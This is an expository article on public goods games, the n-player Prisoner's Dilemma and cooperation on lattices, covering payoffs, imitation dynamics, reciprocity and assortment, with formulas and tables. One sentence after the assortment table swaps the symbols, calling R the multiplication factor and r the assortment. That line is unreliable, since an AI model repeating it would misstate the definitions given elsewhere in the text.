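# Public goods games on lattices and networks, and the n-player Prisoner's Dilemma

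## The public goods game and why cooperators lose in a well-mixed population

A public goods game models a group whose members can each pay towards something that benefits all of them, including those who paid nothing. Economists run it in the laboratory with real money, and biologists and physicists use it to study how cooperation can last among unrelated individuals. Hauert and Szabó (2003), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods Games in Different Geometries*, describe a typical set-up. An experimenter gives four players $10 each, lets them put any part of it into a common pool, then doubles the pool and divides it equally among the four, whatever each put in. If all four put in everything, the pool of $40 grows to $80 and each player ends up with $20.

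Now suppose that one player keeps her $10 while the other three contribute theirs. The pool of $30 becomes $60 and everyone receives $15, so she finishes with $25 and the others with $15. If she had contributed, she would have finished with $20. Each dollar contributed becomes two dollars, but the contributor gets back only 50 cents, and the other $1.50 goes to the rest of the group. Each player therefore does better by holding back, whatever the others do. If all four hold back, the pool stays empty and each keeps the original $10. Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund (2004) note in *The Dynamics of Public Goods* that many people do contribute in such experiments, though contributions dwindle when the game runs for several rounds.

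### Payoffs and the range of r

Theorists usually reduce the choice to two options. A cooperator pays a fixed contribution c into the pool; a defector pays nothing and takes an equal share. Write n for the number of players in the group, i for the number of cooperators among them, and r for the multiplication factor, the number by which the pool grows before the players share it. The cooperators put in i·c, the pool becomes r·i·c, and each of the n players receives an equal part:

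cooperator's payoff = r·i·c/n − c

defector's payoff = r·i·c/n

Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2001), in *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games*, reserve the name for games with 1 < r < n. When everyone cooperates, each player earns (r − 1)c, which is more than the zero earned in a group of defectors only if r > 1. A player who switches from defecting to cooperating pays c and gets back r·c/n, which is a net loss of c − r·c/n if r < n. In the dollar example, r is 2, n is 4 and c is $10, so the loss is $5.

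With n = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs look like this:

| Cooperators among the other four players | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from defecting | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Payoff from cooperating | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The gap is 0.4 in every column. The gap between a defector and a cooperator in the same group is larger. It equals the full contribution of 1 whatever the value of r, because both receive the same share and only the cooperator has contributed. Hauert and Szabó point out that defectors therefore do better than the cooperators in their group even when r is larger than n, where each contribution returns more to the contributor than they put in. Which of these two gaps governs behaviour matters a good deal, and it depends on whom players copy.

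The cost of cooperating depends only on the ratio r/n. Players get back 50 cents of each dollar they contribute, whether six players share a tripled pool or four share a doubled one. Adding members at a fixed r lowers this return. With two players the game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, though both would earn more if both cooperated. The payoffs in larger groups can also be expressed exactly in terms of pairwise payoffs.

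### Copying in a well-mixed population

In evolutionary game theory, the members of a population need not work out their best move. Each has a strategy, here cooperating or defecting, and earns a payoff with it. Strategies that earn more become more common, either because payoff stands for offspring, who inherit their parent's strategy, or, among people, because individuals imitate those who are doing well.

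The 2004 paper by Hauert and colleagues sets out a simple version of imitation. Now and then a player picks another at random as a model and compares payoffs. If the model earns less, the player changes nothing. If the model earns more, the player adopts the model's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. In a large population this rule leads to the replicator equation, which for two strategies reads

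dx/dt = x(1 − x)(P_C − P_D)

Here x is the fraction of cooperators, and P_C and P_D are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. The factor x(1 − x) reflects how often a player considers copying someone with the other strategy. It is zero when everyone uses the same strategy, so copying alone cannot bring back a strategy that has died out.

In a well-mixed population groups form at random and nobody has fixed neighbours. Each of a player's n − 1 group-mates is then a cooperator with probability x, whatever the player itself does, and the player can expect (n − 1)x cooperators around it. A cooperator adds itself to that number and pays for doing so:

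P_D = r·c·(n − 1)x/n

P_C = r·c·[(n − 1)x + 1]/n − c

P_D − P_C = c − r·c/n

A cooperator's expected disadvantage does not depend on x, so it is the same whether cooperators are rare or nearly everyone, and it is positive whenever r is below n. Cooperators therefore spread only if r exceeds n, when contributing is no longer a sacrifice. Below that value, a single defector is enough to start a decline in which the ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks exponentially. In the example with n = 5 and r = 3, the ratio halves about every 1.7 units of time.

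Defectors earn more than cooperators throughout the decline in cooperation, but their gains do not last. The average payoff in the population is (r − 1)c·x, where x is the fraction of cooperators, so it falls in proportion to x and reaches zero when no cooperators remain.

Any rule under which players copy higher earners more readily than lower ones, not just proportional copying, pushes the population toward defection, though the choice of rule affects the speed. Random grouping gives cooperators and defectors the same chances of having any given number of cooperators among their co-players, so cooperators' payoffs have the same distribution as defectors', shifted down by c − r·c/n.

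Defectors earn more than cooperators in every mixed group, but they can still earn less overall. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002), in *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*, give an example with two groups of ten and r = 5. The first group has eight cooperators, who earn $3 each, and two defectors, who earn $4. The second has two cooperators, who earn nothing, and eight defectors, who earn $1. Defectors earn a dollar more in each group, but averaged over both, cooperators earn $2.40 and defectors $1.60, because most cooperators are in the higher-earning group and most defectors are in the other. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. When r is below n, it requires cooperators to be grouped together more often than chance would produce, which random grouping rules out. Fixed neighbours can produce such grouping. *Cooperation and competition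 between pair and multi-player social games in spatial populations* reports that the lowest r at which cooperators survive is 3.74 on a square lattice, compared with five, the group size, in a well-mixed population.

### Players on a lattice

A square lattice is a grid with one player on each site. Simulations usually join opposite edges so that no player sits on a boundary. In the four-neighbour version (the von Neumann neighbourhood), a player's neighbours are those to the north, south, east and west. The eight-neighbour version (the Moore neighbourhood) adds the four diagonal sites. A game between a player and all its k neighbours has n = k + 1 members, which is five in the first version and nine in the second.

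Every player is the centre of one such group and also belongs to the groups centred on its k neighbours, so a cooperator contributes c to each of k + 1 groups. A player's all-groups payoff is the sum of its earnings from these groups, and its single-group payoff is what it earns in the group centred on itself. Szabó and Hauert, in *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, call the sum the rigorous choice but use the single-group payoff because it is quicker to compute and, they report, changes the dynamics only slightly. Using the sum gives distant players more influence. With eight neighbours, whether a player changes strategy depends on the strategies in a 7 × 7 square around it, as Hauert and colleagues note in the volunteering paper.

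The players also copy locally. A common rule, pairwise comparison, has a player look at one randomly chosen neighbour and adopt that neighbour's strategy with probability

1/(1 + exp[(own payoff − other's payoff)/K])

K is the noise, a measure of how often players copy someone who earns less. If the two payoffs are equal, the probability of copying is one half. At K = 0.1, a player copies a neighbour who earns 0.1 more with probability 0.73 and one who earns 0.1 less with probability 0.27; for a neighbour who earns 0.5 less, the probability falls below 1 per cent. As K approaches zero, players always copy a better earner and never a worse one. When K is very large, the probability stays near one half whatever the payoffs are, a limit known as weak selection. The effect of K depends on the size of the payoffs, so at the same K players tend to copy lower earners less often when they add up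 their earnings from five games than when they count one.

Szabó and Hauert also add a small switching cost to the player's own payoff, which makes players slower to change strategy. *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game* uses the formula without this cost.

In a simulation, the program picks a player at random and one of its neighbours, calculates both payoffs, and lets the player copy the neighbour with the probability above. One step, often called a Monte Carlo step, consists of as many such events as there are players, so each player has on average one chance to change. Hauert and Szabó, who use a slightly different copying rule, let lattices of 200 × 200 players settle for 5,000 steps and take averages over another 5,000. Other programs update all players at once, which corresponds to non-overlapping generations.

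Symbols vary between papers. Hauert and Szabó write N for the group size, whereas Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein (2002), in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, write N for the population size and n for the group size.

| Symbol or term | Meaning | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| n | number of players in one game | N or G |
| r | number by which the pool grows before sharing | synergy factor, enhancement factor, interest rate |
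| c | a cooperator's contribution to one game | often set to 1 |
| k | number of neighbours | degree |
| K | noise in copying | |
| R | assortment: how much likelier a cooperator is than a defector to have a given group-mate who cooperates; zero in a large well-mixed population | in the Prisoner's Dilemma, R often means the reward for mutual cooperation |
| survival threshold | value of r above which cooperators persist | r with a subscript c |
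| takeover threshold | value of r above which defectors die out | r with a subscript d |

### From the commons to the lattice

The conflict between private and common interest is much older than these models. Its best-known modern statement is *The Tragedy of the Commons*, by the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968), who pictured herdsmen sharing a pasture. A herdsman who adds an animal gains nearly all of its value, while all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin argued that pollution is the same problem in reverse, since a polluter's own share of the harm from his waste is smaller than the cost of cleaning it up. This reasoning is very close to the public goods game. If the cost is c and the share is r·c/n, the share is smaller than the cost when r < n.

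Researchers moved from mixed populations to neighbourhoods by studying the Prisoner's Dilemma. Nowak and Sigmund (1999), in *Games on Grids*, trace this step to a chapter in Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), where players on a grid meet the same four neighbours repeatedly and so can retaliate. Martin Nowak and Robert May removed the repetition in 1992. In their model, each player plays one round against each neighbour, and then all players simultaneously adopt the strategy of the highest scorer among themselves and their neighbours. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns T from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are 0.

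A straight border between cooperators and defectors shows why cooperators can survive. With eight neighbours, a cooperator at the border has five cooperators beside it and earns 5, while a defector facing it touches three cooperators and earns 3T. The cooperators advance if T is below 5/3, or below 2 in versions where players also play against themselves. A lone defector does well, but as its neighbours copy it, it has fewer cooperators to exploit. For T between 1.8 and 2.0, Nowak and May found that the two strategies coexisted in constantly shifting patterns, with cooperators settling at about 32 per cent of the population from almost any starting point. Huberman and Glance objected in 1993 that this depended on all players updating at once, since defectors took over when players updated one at a time. The objection weakens that result but does not apply to lattices in general. Players update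 one at a time in Szabó and Hauert's public goods game, and cooperators survive there if r is high enough.

Lattice games played in whole groups followed in 2002 and 2003. Schweitzer and colleagues presented what they believed was the first true five-person game on a lattice, but its payoffs came from pairwise Prisoner's Dilemmas among the five members, with no common pool. Szabó and Hauert used a common pool with groups of five, mainly to study what happens when players may also stay out of the game. Hauert and Szabó then varied the neighbourhood, comparing groups of five and nine on the square lattice with groups of seven on a honeycomb.

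## The n-player Prisoner's Dilemma and its exact relation to the public goods game

The n-player Prisoner's Dilemma is a family of group games that includes the public goods game with r between 1 and n. Psychologists and economists worked out definitions in the 1970s by asking which features of the two-player dilemma should remain when a player faces several others at once. The definitions in use agree on most games but differ over public goods games in which r exceeds n.

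Let j stand for the number of cooperators among a player's n − 1 group-mates. Let C(j) be what the player earns by cooperating and D(j) what it earns by defecting. In this notation the public goods payoffs are

C(j) = r·c·(j + 1)/n − c

D(j) = r·c·j/n

### Three definitions

The shortest definition comes from a review of psychological experiments. Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, asks for only two things:

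D(j) > C(j) for every j from 0 to n − 1

C(n − 1) > D(0)

The first inequality makes defecting the better choice whatever the others do. The second makes everyone better off when all cooperate than when all defect. Dawes chose them because both compare outcomes for the same person. During a pollution alert, it is hard to weigh a driver's convenience against the dirty air a cyclist breathes, but each resident can tell which of two outcomes is better for them.

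Thomas Schelling had already given a fuller version in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). It also requires that every player does better the more of the others cooperate, and that some smallest number of cooperators, greater than one, earn more than they would if everybody defected, even with the rest of the group free-riding on them. In the public goods game, i cooperators each earn r·i·c/n − c, so the minimum coalition size is the smallest whole number above n/r. With n = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, it is two. Two cooperators among three defectors earn 0.2 each, while the defectors earn 1.2 each.

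How the minimum coalition grows with group size depends on whether r or each player's return per dollar contributed stays fixed. If r stays at 3, more than a third of the players must cooperate before cooperators do better than if nobody cooperated, so a group of 300 needs 101 of them. If every dollar contributed always returns 60 cents to each player, two cooperators are enough in a group of any size. Schelling's lighthouse resembles this second case. Once enough whalers join to spread its cost, it pays them to build it, however many others use it. Limiting the catch is different, because enough ships that don't limit theirs can cancel the benefit to any number that do.

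Some biologists instead compare a defector's payoff with that of a cooperator in the same group, as Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015) do in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*. In a group with j + 1 cooperators, each cooperator has j cooperating group-mates and each defector has j + 1, so the condition becomes D(j + 1) > C(j). In the public goods game, D(j + 1) always exceeds C(j) by c, so the condition holds at every value of r.

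| | What the definition says about defecting | Further conditions | Public goods games that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawes | a player always loses by switching to cooperation | all cooperating beats all defecting | 1 < r < n |
| Schelling | a player always loses by switching to cooperation | the same, and everyone gains from each extra cooperator among the others; minimum coalition above one | 1 < r < n |
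| Hilbe and colleagues | defectors earn more than the cooperators in their group | the same, and nobody loses from an extra cooperator among the others | every r above 1 |

### From the pool to pairs

In many of the games that Dawes reviews, each extra cooperator adds the same amount to everyone's payoff, and a player who switches to cooperation loses the same amount whatever the others do. The payoffs for cooperating and defecting, plotted against the number of other cooperators, are then parallel straight lines. Dawes calls these games uniform. The public goods game is uniform because both lines rise by r·c/n with each other cooperator and lie c − r·c/n apart.

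Dawes reports Hamburger's 1973 proof that a uniform game is equivalent to a set of two-player Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which each member of the group plays every other member at the same time and makes one choice for all of them. Hauert and Szabó give the conversion for the public goods game. In the pairwise version, a cooperator gives each group-mate a benefit β and pays a cost γ per group-mate, while a defector does neither.

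In a group with i cooperators, a defector receives β from each of them, so it earns i·β. In the public goods game it earns r·i·c/n. The two agree for every i if

β = r·c/n

A cooperator receives β from the other i − 1 cooperators and pays γ for each of its n − 1 group-mates:

(i − 1)β − (n − 1)γ

Its payoff from the pool is r·i·c/n − c. Since β = r·c/n, the terms in i cancel, which leaves (n − 1)γ = c − r·c/n, or

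γ = (n − r)c/(n(n − 1))

With n = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, β is 0.6 and γ is 0.1. If four of the five players cooperate, each cooperator earns 3 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.1 = 1.4 in the pairwise games and 3 × 4/5 − 1 = 1.4 in the public goods game. The defector earns 2.4 in both cases.

The two games look different because a contributor to a pool gets back part of its own contribution, while a cooperator in the pairwise game gets nothing from its own act. The translation subtracts the returned part from the cost. In the example, a contributor pays 1 and recovers 0.6, so its net cost is 0.4, or 0.1 for each of the four group-mates it helps. A two-player game of this kind is a Prisoner's Dilemma if β > γ > 0. The first inequality holds when r > 1 and the second when r < n.

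Solving the same equations for c and r gives the reverse translation:

c = β + (n − 1)γ

r = n·β/(β + (n − 1)γ)

By these formulas, experiments without a pool can also be public goods games. In the "give some" game that Dawes describes, each of five players either keeps $8 or has the experimenter give $3 to each of the other four. If all give, each receives $12, and if all keep, each has $8. A lone keeper ends with $20 and the four givers with $9 each. Giving therefore provides $3 to each group-mate and costs the giver $8, or $2 per group-mate, so the formulas yield c = $11 and r = 15/11, about 1.36. In the equivalent pool game, a player pays in $11 and gets $3 of it back, for the same net cost of $8. The fixed $8 that everyone starts with shifts all payoffs equally and does not affect the comparison.

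In Dawes's "take some" game, which he likens to pollution, players choose whether to harm each other instead of whether to help. Each of three players holds up a red or a blue chip. A red chip earns its holder $3 but costs all three players $1 each. A blue chip earns its holder $1 and costs nobody anything. Choosing blue instead of red saves the other two players $1 each and leaves the chooser $1 worse off, so β is $1 and γ is $0.50. This is a public goods game with c = $2 and r = 1.5.

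Because the conversion is so direct, Hauert and Szabó stop distinguishing between the two games once they have given it, and *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas* describes the n-person Prisoner's Dilemma as the stereotypical public goods game. The equivalence holds at a given group size, however, and comparisons between sizes need more care. The ratio of benefit to cost is

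β/γ = r(n − 1)/(n − r)

At r = 3, β/γ is 9 in a group of four, 6 in a group of five and 4 in a group of nine, and it approaches 3 in very large groups. Barcelo and Capraro (2015), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, use the name n-person Prisoner's Dilemma for a game in which only the other players share the benefit of a cooperator's act. If the total benefit and the cost stay the same as the group grows, β/γ does not change in this game. In their experiments, larger groups cooperated more in the public goods game and less in the n-person Prisoner's Dilemma. A result about group size in one game therefore does not carry over to the other unless the payoffs match at each size.

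### Where the equivalence ends

The translation works only when the payoff lines are parallel. A set of pairwise games adds up to a public goods game if defecting gains a player the same amount against a cooperator as against a defector. In Nowak and May's model, defecting gains a player T − 1 against a cooperator and nothing against a defector, so no choice of r and c reproduces that game. If the value of the pool is not proportional to the contributions, an extra cooperator is worth more in some groups than in others, and no single β fits. Many such games still meet Schelling's definition. In one of his sketches, the group gets most of the benefit once slightly more than half the players cooperate, and its total earnings peak when about three-quarters do. With proportional returns, the total is always highest when everyone contributes.

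At r = n the cost γ is zero, because each contribution returns its full value to the player who made it. Above n it is negative, so a player who wants to earn as much as possible would contribute whatever the others do. Take n = 5, r = 6 and c = 1, and suppose four players cooperate. They earn 3.8 each and the defector earns 4.8. If the defector also contributed, all five would earn 5, so defecting lowers the defector's payoff by 0.2, though it keeps them 1 ahead of the others.

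Imitation can produce the opposite result. If these five players form a closed group and copy whichever member earns more, they copy the defector, who still earns c more than each contributor. The players stop contributing one after another, and earnings fall from as much as 5 each to zero. This happens for any value of r if players compare themselves only with members of the same group.

A large well-mixed population, where cooperators spread once r exceeds n, lies at the other extreme. Populations of intermediate size fall between the two. Suppose groups of n form at random from a population of Z players, who copy one another according to their average earnings. A cooperator cannot be its own group-mate, so it expects slightly fewer cooperators around it than a defector does, by (n − 1)/(Z − 1). Putting this difference into the payoffs shows that cooperators earn more on average only if

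r > n(Z − 1)/(Z − n)

For groups of five, r must exceed 5.2 in a population of 100 and 9 in a population of 10. When the population size Z is 5, everyone is in a single closed group and no finite r is large enough. Neither case applies to players on a lattice, because they copy neighbours with whom they share some groups but not others.

### Reciprocity in repeated games

Players who meet repeatedly can make their cooperation depend on what others did in earlier rounds. The best-known rule of this kind for two players is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It can sustain cooperation because a player who defects loses the other's cooperation in the next round.

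Dawes argues that this mechanism depends on there being only two players. With two, the whole harm of a defection falls on one person, who knows who caused it and can respond to that person alone. In a group of five, a player who stops contributing in response to one defector also hurts three cooperators, who may stop in turn. Pan, Hao and colleagues (2015) study this loss of control in another way in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game*, asking whether one player can choose a rule that fixes the others' average total earnings, whatever they do. This is possible in the two-player game, but in the public goods game only if the group or the multiplication factor is small.

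A modeller who extends tit-for-tat to groups must decide how many of a player's group-mates have to cooperate for the player to continue cooperating. Joshi (1987), in *Evolution of cooperation by reciprocation within structured demes*, compared all the possible thresholds. The strictest reciprocators continue only if all their group-mates cooperated in the previous round, and the softest continue if at least one did. Defectors make up the rest of the population, and groups form at random in each generation. A player's payoff in a round is the average of what it would earn in separate Prisoner's Dilemmas against each group-mate. Hauert and Szabó use the sum, which is n − 1 times the average, so payoff differences change in size but not in sign.

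Strict reciprocators can take over only if they start above a threshold frequency, which rises with group size. With one set of payoffs and an average of five rounds, the threshold is 30 per cent in groups of three and 44 per cent in groups of four.

The same reasoning applied to the public goods game shows why. Let p be the fraction of strict reciprocators and M the average number of rounds. In the first round a reciprocator earns c − r·c/n less than it would by defecting. After that it earns (r − 1)c per round if all its n − 1 group-mates are reciprocators too. Random grouping produces that with probability p to the power n − 1. In every other group contributions cease after the first round and nobody earns anything. Strict reciprocators therefore do better than defectors when

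p^(n−1) · (M − 1)(r − 1) > 1 − r/n

At r = 3 and M = 5, p must exceed 47 per cent in groups of five, 76 per cent in groups of ten and 96 per cent in groups of fifty. If one player in a hundred is a reciprocator, the chance that all four group-mates in a group of five are reciprocators is one in a hundred million.

Players with softer rules need fewer like-minded group-mates. In one of Joshi's examples with groups of five, the softest reciprocators can establish themselves from a frequency of 5 per cent, whereas the strictest need 55 per cent. But soft reciprocators never eliminate defectors, because defecting pays in a group that tolerates one defector. Soft reciprocators earn more than a defector would only where there are exactly enough of them to sustain cooperation, so that it would collapse if one defected instead. Such groups become rarer as group size increases. The chance that exactly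 half of a player's group-mates are reciprocators is at most 31 per cent with six group-mates and 25 per cent with ten. Joshi also describes how, with particular payoffs, soft reciprocators can gain a foothold first and successively stricter ones can then replace them until the defectors are gone.

The best-known statement of the problem is Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1988 model of the repeated n-person Prisoner's Dilemma. According to Henrich and Boyd (2001), the model implies that selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups larger than about ten unless the members are very closely related.

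Boyd later revised part of this conclusion. Schonmann and Boyd (2016), in *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*, accept that reciprocators cannot spread from rarity when groups form at random, because each one loses payoff by cooperating in the first round and gets nothing afterwards. But they dispute how earlier models represented relatedness. Those models gave every group-mate of a cooperator the same raised chance of being a cooperator, independently of the others. When relatedness comes from limited migration, the chances are linked, because finding one relative in a group makes further relatives more likely. Cooperators are then concentrated in fewer groups, which are more likely to contain enough of them.

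With relatedness of 0.1, rare cooperators have an assortment R of 0.1. If group-mates cooperated independently, a cooperator in a group of 100 would have about a 0.4 per cent chance of being in a group where at least a fifth of members cooperate, and the chance would shrink towards zero in larger groups. Under Schonmann and Boyd's distribution, the chance in a large group is 0.8 to the ninth power, or 13 per cent. The chance that at least nine-tenths cooperate is one in a billion. Schonmann and Boyd conclude that modest relatedness is enough for reciprocators who continue when a small fraction of the group cooperates, while those who insist on near-universal cooperation need high relatedness. In the revised model, lenient reciprocity is therefore viable in large groups because of assortment as well as repetition.

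Hilbe and colleagues reach a similar view of repetition using a different reciprocal strategy, proportional tit-for-tat, which cooperates with probability j/(n − 1) after a round in which j group-mates cooperated. In an infinitely repeated game, a player using it always earns exactly the average of the others' payoffs. Generous variants let the player fall behind when the others do not fully cooperate. In the variant they simulated, the generous player earns a dollar less than under full cooperation when the others average 80 cents less. This generosity limits the damage from an accidental defection, but defectors can exploit it.

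The simulated population was well mixed and contained defectors, unconditional cooperators, proportional tit-for-tat players, generous players and extortioners, who keep the others' average earnings at 80 per cent of their own. Generous players were the most common in groups smaller than six, and more selfish strategies prevailed in larger ones. A formula explains the change. If s is the ratio of the others' shortfall to the generous player's own, so that s = 0.8 in this case, a single defector does better than a group of generous players when

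n > (2 − s)/(1 − s)

which is six for s = 0.8. A generous strategy that resists defectors in a group of 100 would need s above 0.99, leaving almost no room for generosity. Groups also did worse as they grew when mutants could adopt any rule based on the previous round, so the result does not hinge on the choice of five strategies.

Players with longer memories may do better. *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation* reports that both factors help cooperation in repeated public goods games. In *Kooperative Strategien im Gefangenendilemma*, Diekmann and Manhart ran simulations with 2 to 30 players and found that some "nice" strategies, such as tit-for-tat, still did relatively well in larger groups. They add that this does not solve the cooperation problem. A strategy can outrank its rivals even when few players cooperate.

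### The pairwise game on a lattice

Much of the early lattice work on the Prisoner's Dilemma used the two-player game, sometimes repeated. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in a Lattice-Structured Population* (1997), tit-for-tat players and defectors start at random sites and each plays the repeated two-player game with its nearest neighbours. If players instead meet each of their k neighbours once in a pairwise game with benefit β and cost γ, a cooperator with j cooperating neighbours earns j·β − k·γ and a defector with the same neighbours earns j·β. Under the translation, these are exactly their single-group payoffs in a public goods game with n = k + 1. With four neighbours, a pairwise game in which β is six times γ is the same model as a public goods game with r = 3, provided that players copy by the same rule and the noise K is on the same scale. The two games do not match under the all-groups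 payoff, which also depends on the choices of players two steps away.

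## How overlapping neighbourhoods change what cooperators and defectors earn

In a large well-mixed population, cooperators and defectors expect the same number of cooperating group-mates, so a cooperator earns c − r·c/n less on average. Where cooperators tend to meet one another, they receive more from their group-mates than defectors do, and this extra income can exceed that difference.

### The assortment condition

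Let p_C be the chance that a given group-mate of a cooperator cooperates, and p_D the same chance for a group-mate of a defector. The assortment R is the difference p_C − p_D. A cooperator expects (n − 1)p_C cooperators around it and adds itself, while a defector expects (n − 1)p_D:

P_C = r·c·[(n − 1)p_C + 1]/n − c

P_D = r·c·(n − 1)p_D/n

Subtracting the second from the first gives

P_C − P_D = r·c·[1 + (n − 1)R]/n − c

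so cooperators earn more on average when

r > n/(1 + (n − 1)R)

With n = 5 and R = 0.25, r must exceed 2.5 instead of 5 for cooperators to earn more than defectors. A cooperator has, on average, 4 × 0.25 = 1 more cooperating group-mate than a defector has. That group-mate's contribution gives the cooperator r·c/5, the same amount it gets back from its own contribution. The two amounts total 2r·c/5, which exceeds the cost c when r > 2.5.

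| Assortment R | n = 5 | n = 9 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.57 | 5 | 9.17 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.88 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.8 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a fixed multiplication factor R, the assortment r needed to favour cooperation levels off at 1/R as groups grow, so a little assortment matters far more in a group of a hundred than in a group of five.

The condition explains why cooperators earned $2.40 on average and defectors $1.60 in the two groups of ten. Cooperators had an average of 5.8 cooperating group-mates and defectors 3.2. Dividing the difference of 2.6 by each player's nine group-mates gives an R of about 0.29. At that R, cooperators earn more on average if r exceeds about 2.8, and r was 5.

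R can also be negative. In a well-mixed population of Z players, R is −1/(Z − 1), which gives the condition found earlier for small populations.

The idea is older than its use on lattices. In 1971 W. D. Hamilton analysed several games between individuals who meet their own type more often than chance, and Alan Grafen used the same arrangement in 1979 (Cooney, Allen and Veller, 2015, *Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process*). Ilan Eshel and Luca Cavalli-Sforza extended it in 1982 with a model in which a fraction m of individuals each meet someone of their own type and the rest meet a random member of the population. Cohen, Lewin-Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation*, restate the result: cooperation can evolve if its cost is smaller than m times its benefit. In the pairwise version of the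 public goods game this condition is γ < R·β, and substituting the values of β and γ gives back the condition on r.

Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, made the argument for the public goods game itself. They split each payoff into what a player gets from its own act and what it gets from the acts of others. If e_C and e_D are the average numbers of cooperators among the group-mates of a cooperator and of a defector, cooperators spread when

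e_C − e_D > n/r − 1

which is the same condition, since e_C − e_D equals (n − 1)R. They use it against a familiar distinction. Biologists call cooperation weakly altruistic if the cooperator recovers its own cost, which here means r > n, and strongly altruistic if it does not, and some hold that only the strong kind deserves the name. Fletcher and Doebeli answer that the distinction predicts the outcome only when groups form at random. If cooperators meet only cooperators, cooperation spreads at any r above 1. If every group contains exactly one cooperator, it loses at every r, however much the cooperator gets back. They leave open where assortment comes from, and regard finding the biological mechanisms behind it as the real problem.

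The single number R is enough to determine average payoffs only because returns are proportional to contributions. Cooney and colleagues describe one arrangement in which, with probability R, all of a cooperator's group-mates cooperate, and otherwise they are random draws from the population. Any other arrangement with the same R gives the same average payoffs, however the cooperators bunch together. In the repeated games with thresholds, by contrast, bunching determined whether cooperation could start.

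If R stayed constant, the payoff difference between cooperators and defectors would not depend on how common cooperators are, and one strategy would always take over. On a lattice, R depends on how cooperators and defectors are arranged, so it changes as players copy their neighbours. Calculating the payoffs for a particular arrangement requires counting the groups that players share.

### Twelve partners, four models

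On a square lattice where each player has four neighbours, a player belongs to five groups. The group centred on the player contains its four direct neighbours. The group centred on its northern neighbour contains that neighbour again, the two players diagonally to the north, and the player two steps north. The other three groups follow the same pattern to the east, south and west.

| Partners | How many | Groups each shares with the player |
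|---|---|---|
| Direct neighbours | 4 | 2 |
| Diagonal neighbours | 4 | 2 |
| Players two steps away in a straight line | 4 | 1 |

That makes 12 partners who fill 20 places, four in each of the five groups. Flores, Amaral and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation in regular lattices*, use the numbers of shared groups as weights, giving the player itself a weight of five because it contributes to all its groups. Let A be the number of cooperators among the eight direct and diagonal neighbours, and B the number among the four players two steps away. With c = 1, the all-groups payoffs are

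cooperator: (r/5)(5 + 2A + B) − 5

defector: (r/5)(2A + B)

*Inertia in spatial public goods games under weak selection* (Wang and Szolnoki, 2023) derives the same weights using random walks. Each walk goes from a player to the centre of one of its groups, which may be the player itself, and then to a member of that group. Of the 25 possible walks, five lead back to the player, 16 to the eight near partners and four to the far ones.

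Each group on this lattice is still equivalent to a set of pairwise games, so a player in effect plays the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma twice with each of eight partners and once with each of four others. A cooperator pays γ in all 20 games.

In the standard model, a player earns payoffs from games with 12 others but copies strategies only from its four direct neighbours. Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*, treat whom players earn from and whom they imitate as separate modelling choices. A cooperator's contributions also benefit the four neighbours it might copy, so it raises the payoffs of its own competitors. Under some copying rules, this can cancel what it gains from having cooperators nearby.

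Each decision to copy depends on the strategies of 18 players, including the two being compared, because those two have different sets of partners. Some of the 18 are not neighbours on the lattice. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009) point out in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games* that belonging to the same groups links players who have no direct connection on the lattice.

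Cooperators can earn more than defectors even when they have no cooperating neighbours, as on a checkerboard where the two alternate. A cooperator's four diagonal neighbours and the four players two steps away in a straight line also cooperate, and they fill 12 of its 20 places. A defector's only cooperating co-players are its direct neighbours, which fill 8 of its 20 places. R is therefore 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and cooperators earn more when r is above 5/1.8, or about 2.78.

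### What players earn at a border, in a block and alone

Suppose cooperators fill one half of a large lattice and defectors the other, with a straight border between them. A cooperator on the border has three cooperating direct neighbours and two cooperating diagonal neighbours, so A = 5. Three of the four players two steps away also cooperate, so B = 3. The defector facing it has one cooperating direct neighbour, two cooperating diagonal neighbours and one cooperator two steps away, so A = 3 and B = 1. Counting the same way for other arrangements gives the following payoffs for a cooperator and a defector who are direct neighbours.

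| Arrangement | Cooperator's count | Cooperator earns | Defector's count | Defector earns | Cooperator leads above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight border | 5 + 2×5 + 3 = 18 | 18r/5 − 5 | 2×3 + 1 = 7 | 7r/5 | 25/11 ≈ 2.27 |
| Corner of a 2×2 block of cooperators | 5 + 2×3 + 0 = 11 | 11r/5 − 5 | 2×2 + 1 = 5 | r | 25/6 ≈ 4.17 |
| Lone cooperator among defectors | 5 + 0 + 0 = 5 | r − 5 | 2×1 + 0 = 2 | 2r/5 | 25/3 ≈ 8.33 |
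| Lone defector among cooperators | 5 + 2×7 + 4 = 23 | 23r/5 − 5 | 2×8 + 4 = 20 | 4r | 25/3 ≈ 8.33 |

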